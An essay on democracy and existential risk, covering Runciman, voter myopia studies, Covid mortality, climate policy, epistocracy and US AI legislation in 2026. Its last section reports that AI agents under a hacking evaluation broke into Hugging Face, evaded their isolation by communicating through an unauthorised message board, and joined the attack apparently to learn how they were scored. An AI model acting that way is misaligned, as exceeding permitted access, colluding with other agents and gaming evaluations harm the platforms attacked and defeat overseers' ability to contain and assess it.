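Runciman had specialists of this kind nearby at Cambridge, where the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in 2012. Its researchers study dangers that could cause human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, and how to reduce them. Runciman's 2018 article for the Cambridge alumni magazine, *It is likely that democracy will fail in the 21st century*, describes him as leader of the democracy research strand at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which studies the social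 and political effects of AI.

He told Fitch that people at CSER increasingly recognised that "the pure air of existential-risk thinking" does not connect with most of the public. He wanted them to relate these dangers to everyday political decisions without dwelling so much on the apocalypse that people neglected practical problems. He also thought art could help. He knew nobody who had read Cormac McCarthy's *The Road* without being "completely freaked out and moved by it", and he said that a politician who could link the novel to Bostrom's anxieties about superintelligence would own the future.

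The idea is attractive, but *The Road* is an odd choice. McCarthy never explains what destroyed the world, so a frightened reader can't tell what anyone should have done to prevent it. The novel also follows a father and son who survived, so it describes something like Parfit's first war rather than extinction, which would leave no characters. Bostrom warned in 2002 about a "good-story bias", in which people find a disaster plausible because they have seen films like it. He thought people probably underrate sudden extinction because it makes a poor film. A politician who relied on novels might get voters to care about the future but lead them to fear the disasters that make the best stories.

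Runciman also brought the researchers to a wider audience through his podcast *Talking Politics*. His interview with Rees, which CSER announced in *Talking Politics* (2019), was about which of the great threats is the most dangerous. The episode notes for Runciman and Carr's *Talking Politics Guide to ... Existential Risk* list four categories: climate change, biological terror or error, nuclear weapons, and AI and other new technology. In the notes, "existential" has a looser meaning than Bostrom's and includes a severe setback to civilisation.

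Rees's emphasis differs from Runciman's chapter. He was concerned about biological accidents as well as attacks, and about how easily a modern society might break down once its hospitals were overwhelmed. According to the notes, machine learning had not yet reached the level of an existential risk and "real stupidity" would be the greater worry for some decades, although AI could make some cyberattacks much worse. This judgment predates ChatGPT. Rees called himself a technical optimist and a political pessimist, which is close to Runciman's position. But Rees reached it by thinking about particular technologies, whereas Runciman started from the history of democracy.

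A later episode, recorded at CSER, featured Rachel Bronson, president of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which had just moved its Doomsday Clock, a symbolic measure of how near the world is to disaster, 20 seconds closer to midnight. Talking Politics said she explained why the world was more dangerous than at the height of the Cold War. According to the notes to the Rees episode, the use of some nuclear weapons in one region had become more likely since the Cold War, but a global nuclear catastrophe had become less likely. The two views are compatible, since the clock also reflects other dangers, but a citizen who simply followed the experts would not know whether to fear nuclear war more or less than in 1983.

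Runciman also supervised a Cambridge doctoral thesis critical of the field, *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being* (Hecker, 2018). Hecker observes that existential risk researchers come from physics, computer science, philosophy, economics and many other disciplines, but that history and political theory have little place in their work. Hecker argues that these researchers therefore think their concerns are newer than they are. Martin Heidegger, Hannah Arendt and Günther Anders wrote about technology and human survival in the decades after the Second World War. Anders thought that people had become able to produce effects far larger than they could imagine, which aptly describes the difficulty that Runciman hoped *The Road* might overcome.

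Hecker's larger complaint is that the field turns the future into a technological optimisation problem. Runciman may not share this view, but it matters for the claim about expert control. If researchers describe survival as a search for the best technical solution, voters will understandably appear to have nothing to contribute. Part of the distance between democracy and existential risk may then come from how a small group of people chose to define the subject.

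### Robots and corporations

Outside the chapter on catastrophe, Runciman treats intelligent machines as much more familiar. In the alumni magazine he complained that people draw on too much history when they worry about politics and too little when they worry about technology. They fear heartless, super-capable robots, he argued, but they have had the same fears about corporations for hundreds of years.

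The extract from *How Democracy Ends* in The Economist develops the comparison. People create corporations for their own convenience, but corporations have no conscience, can outlive their makers and may end up directing the people they were supposed to serve. Allianz, Daimler, Deutsche Bank and Siemens survived the destruction of Germany in the first half of the twentieth century and are still among its largest companies. Corporations also reproduce by setting up other corporations. Runciman takes from Thomas Hobbes the idea that the state is an artificial creature too, a kind of robot that people built to master the other robots. It eventually did so. In 1858 Britain nationalised the East India Company, which had fought wars and raised taxes, and at the start of the twentieth century Theodore Roosevelt broke up American monopolies.

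Runciman based *The Handover* (2023) on this comparison. He argues that people began handing over control to artificial agents centuries ago, when they built modern states and corporations, and that AI is arriving in a world that these agents already run. He therefore thinks the most important issue is how the new machines combine with the old ones. The *Lewis-Runciman transcript* (2023) opens with the journalist Helen Lewis asking him about the OpenAI board's decision a few days earlier to dismiss the company's head, Sam Altman. Altman was back within a week, after most of the staff threatened to leave. The board had the legal power to direct a leading AI company but found that it could not use that power, even though no machine had escaped anyone's control. *The Handover* remains Runciman's fullest account of AI, although he has since also covered technology on his podcast *Past Present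 Future*.

The comparison with corporations makes democratic control of AI seem more achievable than the chapter on catastrophe does, because corporations are also powerful and artificial, and states have brought them under control before. But they did it slowly and after a great deal of harm. The East India Company was more than 250 years old when Britain nationalised it, and it had ruled much of India for about a century. Britain survived the company's abuses and so could learn from them. Runciman's history is a useful guide to regulating AI if the worst mistakes with it can also be survived. But if one of them could be final, Bostrom's objection applies to Hobbes's state as well, since it too would have to act before the danger had been demonstrated.

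## Are democracies worse than other governments at preventing disaster?

Any government can fail to act before a danger is apparent, so if democracies handle existential risk badly, the cause may be democracy itself or the general difficulty of prevention. To find out which, it helps to know how voters treat politicians who prevent disasters, and how governments behave when they don't have to worry about voters.

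### Votes for relief

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with votes, county by county, in the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences and earthquake planning. They compared each county with itself over time so that long-standing party loyalties would not distort the result.

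Raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, at a cost of roughly $27,000 per extra vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes. Yet spending another $6.7 million on preparedness prevented an estimated $49.4 million of damage in the next election cycle alone, or about $7 for every dollar spent. Including the benefits in later years raised the estimate to about $15. These are average returns, so the next project might save less. The government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and only $195 million a year on preparedness.

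Part of the explanation may be that voters like receiving money, which has little to do with how they think about the future. Relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals. Money for clearing debris, which helps a whole town, won no more votes than money for flood defences. That is no reassurance about existential risk, because nobody receives a payment when a plague is prevented.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, object that election returns do not show what voters want. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021, and 69 percent wanted the government to put prevention before relief, while 20 percent wanted the reverse. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also put prevention first. The survey then described imaginary governors running for re-election, some of whom had raised taxes and cut other programmes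 to pay for disaster spending. Spending more on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. Referendum results are weaker evidence of the same preference. Between 1990 and 2022, voters approved nine of eleven disaster preparedness measures that state legislatures had put to them, slightly above the usual approval rate.

The two studies are compatible. The people in the survey had just read what each governor spent, whereas real voters seldom hear about a levee strengthened in a dry year. Gilens and colleagues suspect that this lack of information explains why prevention doesn't win votes, and they cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. If so, politicians could help by publicising prevention. But survey respondents gave up nothing by approving of prevention, and people can easily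 picture the flood that a levee is meant to stop. They may be less willing to fund defences against something they have never seen.

### Covid-19

Both studies cover only the United States, so they cannot show whether a government without elections would have built more levees. The pandemic allows a comparison between democracies and autocracies. Early in 2020, many observers admired how quickly China responded, for example by building a hospital in Wuhan in about ten days. Official death counts later seemed to confirm that autocracies were coping better.

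Knutsen and Kolvani's *Fighting the Disease or Manipulating the Data?* (2022) compares Covid-19 deaths in democracies and autocracies, covering up to 175 countries with figures to September 2021. The more democratic countries had reported an average of 116 deaths per 100,000 people, and the more autocratic ones 39. But The Economist's estimates of excess mortality, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times, suggest that autocracies had left 152 deaths per 100,000 unreported and democracies 51. Adding these to the reported deaths gives about 191 for autocracies and 167 for democracies.

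After allowing for wealth, age and other differences, Knutsen and Kolvani found no clear overall link between democracy and excess deaths. The competence of the state mattered much more. The most impartial and rule-abiding administrations were associated with about 320 fewer deaths per 100,000 than the least, and among countries with capable states, democracies did better than autocracies. Many countries publish no usable mortality data, so The Economist filled the gaps with a statistical model whose 121 inputs include measures of democracy. This is a weakness because the estimates are not fully independent of democracy, the variable being tested.

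Other researchers have found a similar reversal. Landman and Smallman-Raynor (2023), in *The politics of COVID-19*, studied 155 countries and found that democracies looked far worse on reported deaths, but high excess mortality was concentrated in poor countries, whether democratic or not. The result most favourable to democracy comes from Martín-Martín, Correa and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic quality and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic*, who found fewer excess deaths in 2020 in countries with higher democracy scores. But only ten of their 80 countries were authoritarian, and the scores include how well the government functions, so the lower mortality may partly reflect effective government rather than democracy.

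None of this supports the idea that autocracies have a general advantage. It is also weak evidence about prevention, because it measures what governments did after the virus had arrived, and they had several waves to correct their mistakes, which they would not have with a pathogen that killed everyone it infected.

The evidence on honesty is more relevant to such a danger, since containing a laboratory accident depends on someone admitting it. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed tainted meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992. Elections do not prevent such concealment, however. Karlinsky and Shayo (2026), in *Manipulation of information in times of crisis*, estimate that Covid killed 12.47 million people in 134 countries in 2020 and 2021, while those countries reported 5.08 million deaths. Governments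 misreported more where institutions and society did little to restrain them, but also where they held elections during the pandemic. A leader facing voters has a reason to hide bad news, and it takes courts, journalists and independent statisticians to make that difficult.

### Climate policy

Climate change is a better test of prevention, because governments have to impose costs now to avoid harm later. Runciman called democracy the planet's biggest enemy in the title of an article. However, *Does democratic backsliding undermine climate policy?* (Bernauer and Böhmelt, 2025) reports that liberal democracies tend to have stricter climate policies than autocracies and have made more progress in cutting emissions. A policy brief from V-Dem, the Swedish institute that rates how democratic countries are, cites research in which the highest level of democracy is associated with 19 percent more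 commitment to climate policy than the lowest. The brief argues for democracy, and governments may not keep their commitments, but this is still the opposite of what Runciman's title suggests.

It is less certain that democracy causes the difference. If it did, one might expect climate policy to weaken as a country became less democratic, but Bernauer and Böhmelt found no evidence of this so far. Any weakening might appear only later, since existing laws and wind farms may remain in place after democracy declines. In *Democracy and Growth in the 21st Century*, Narita (2025) used statistical methods designed to isolate cause and effect, and found that democracy slows the growth of both carbon dioxide emissions and the economy. Some of the apparent success on climate may therefore be a by-product of slower economic growth.

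Runciman's complaint remains persuasive in that democracies can do more than autocracies and still do far too little. Voters have also seen at least some of the effects of climate change.

### Should survival depend on equal votes?

Governments have no records on existential catastrophe to compare, so philosophers have had to argue from indirect evidence. Porter and Gibbons, in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, start from John Rawls, the American philosopher who asked what principles of justice people would choose if they did not know their own position in society. They would not know which generation they belonged to either, so they would want every earlier generation to have guarded against extinction. Rawls insists on democracy, but Porter and Gibbons conclude that these people would have a reason not to insist on it if it might get in the way of preventing extinction.

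Porter and Gibbons think democracies might be worse at preventing disaster, for three familiar reasons. Voters learn little about politics because a single vote almost never decides anything. They also have little incentive to reason well, and may lose friends if they do. Politicians prefer benefits that arrive before the next election. Porter and Gibbons compare choosing a form of government to betting on several horse races after seeing only one colt, which has three legs in casts. The other horses could be in worse condition, but nobody would confidently back this one to win every race. They would therefore let societies experiment with liberal systems that do not give everyone an equal vote, though not with dictatorship.

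Porter and Gibbons doubt that democracy "always" minimises the danger, a standard hardly any system could meet, but they do not claim that any other system would do better. They cite the democracies' poor response to Covid-19 while conceding that most other governments were also unprepared, so the known alternatives have weaknesses too. Their hope rests on systems that have never been tried. Experiments would not settle the matter quickly, because a successful one would show that a system plans well for pensions or floods, and people would still have to guess whether it could prevent extinction.

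In *Democracy and Anthropic Risk* ("anthropic" here means caused by humans), Špecián also worries about irrational voters but would look for better forms of democracy. He relies on the wisdom of crowds, in which many people's random errors cancel out and leave a good collective judgement. The errors do not cancel if everyone is biased in the same direction, so he wants institutions that reduce shared bias. One proposal is to replace elected representatives with randomly chosen citizens. Another is quadratic voting, in which people divide a budget of credits among issues and get votes on each issue equal to the square root of the credits they spend on it. Three votes take nine credits, so people can express strong feelings but use up their credits quickly if they try to dominate.

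Porter and Gibbons list rule by randomly chosen citizens among the alternatives to democracy because they define democracy by equal and universal suffrage. Špecián counts it as a democratic reform, since he defines democracy by including everybody and letting no outsider dictate the result. Much of the dispute is therefore about the definition of democracy. The rest is about whether better-informed people should have more power than others, which Porter and Gibbons would allow a society to try.

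Špecián suggests testing new institutions in a "digital playground", where online communities could adopt different rules and members could leave communities that worked badly. Because failure there would be survivable, we could learn whether people understand quadratic voting, but little about how they would use it to control a nuclear arsenal.

In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue that existential risk researchers hold moral views that most people do not share, and that these views affect which dangers they study and which remedies they recommend. Cremer and Kemp want the field to separate the study of how humanity might die out from visions of an ideal future, to become more diverse, and to submit its policy recommendations to democratic judgement. Otherwise, a small group could use a remote chance of extinction to justify drastic measures such as mass surveillance.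 Under this proposal, scientists would still estimate the odds, but the public would have a say in how much liberty or money to give up for safety.

Kemp goes further in *Goliath's Curse* (2025), a history of more than 400 societies over 5,000 years. His "Goliaths" are hierarchies in which a few people dominate the rest by controlling grain, weapons and land that others cannot easily leave. Elites compete for wealth and status, inequality grows, and the society becomes too brittle to withstand a drought or an invasion. Kemp thinks today's worst dangers likewise come from a few powerful states and companies, and he wants citizens' assemblies and juries to restrain them.

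If Kemp is right, Runciman's stupefied citizens are not the main problem, and an expert body with special powers could become another Goliath. But few of the societies Kemp describes held elections with universal suffrage, so their collapses cannot show how a modern democracy would perform. Many ordinary people survived those collapses, and Kemp says some lived better afterwards.

### Changing course when the first error is final

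In the last chapter of *How Democracy Ends*, Runciman discusses the American philosopher Jason Brennan, who has defended epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, and suggested that people might have to pass a test before they vote. Runciman accepts that voters are often ignorant, but objects that an epistocracy ties power to what the best-informed people currently expect, and so commits a country to one version of the future. When that version turns out to be wrong, the people in charge have every reason to go on believing it. Democracies are erratic, but they avoid getting stuck with a bad idea because they keep changing course.

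The argument works well for economic policy. For existential risk, suppose there are two policies and, using the Stern Review's figures again, one cuts the risk of extinction over a century from 9.5 to 4.9 percent while the other does nothing. Nobody knows which is which. If an expert agency chooses one and keeps it for a hundred years, it has an even chance of being right, so the average risk is 7.2 percent, halfway between the two figures. A democracy that alternates between the policies, spending half the century on each, also faces a risk of about 7.2 percent.

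So changing course does not help by itself. The democracy does better only if it learns from experience and stays longer with the policy that works, and the experts do better only if they know enough to choose better than chance at the start. A democracy facing extinction would have to learn from near misses and smaller accidents.

Some choices leave no chance to try another option. If releasing a particular organism would kill everyone, a country that tries each option in turn will eventually release it. Runciman's restless democracy is then safer than a committed agency only if its other features, such as open argument and the power of courts and legislatures to obstruct, prevent anyone from releasing the organism.

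### Artificial intelligence in 2026

In July 2026, the United States had a smaller accident of the kind a democracy might learn from. OpenAI was evaluating the hacking abilities of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". The independent evaluator METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, meant to be isolated from one another, had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack, mainly, it seems, to learn how the evaluation scored them.

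If Runciman is right that such threats stupefy people, a warning like this should have alarmed them and led to little else. The public was already uneasy. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021. In a Gallup survey the same year, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. But few people had protested. In September 2025, a handful of activists went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London, far fewer people than had gathered in Hyde Park in 1983.

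Much of the pressure in 2026 came from inside the industry. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. *AISN #81* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) described a surge of public attention to the danger. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that its inadequate safeguards had made the July attack foreseeable.

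By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on the most advanced AI, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares them. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

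More than four months after the break-in, there is still no federal law, and the SAFE AI Act has only one Republican backer. Both facts fit Runciman's prediction. The prominence of insiders also fits his view that problem-solving is moving towards specialists. Yet the employees who signed the letter asked an elected government to act, and the bills would give experts new powers under laws that Congress could later change. Those experts would be less detached than the bodies Runciman described to Cohen. People also paid more attention after the warnings, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they freeze.

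China, an autocracy, regulated chatbots early. Since 2023 it has required companies that offer them to the public to register their algorithms and undergo security assessments. But the comparison with democracies is only partial, because the rules also forbid content that might undermine the state, and censoring a chatbot is a different task from keeping control of one. A government that acts quickly to protect its own power can still neglect dangers to everyone.

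American politics in 2026 looks slow rather than paralysed. The campaign against DDT is not generally considered a failure, even though the ban came ten years after *Silent Spring*. With AI, a ten-year delay could be as dangerous as doing nothing. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, most of its measures would not take effect until mid-2028.
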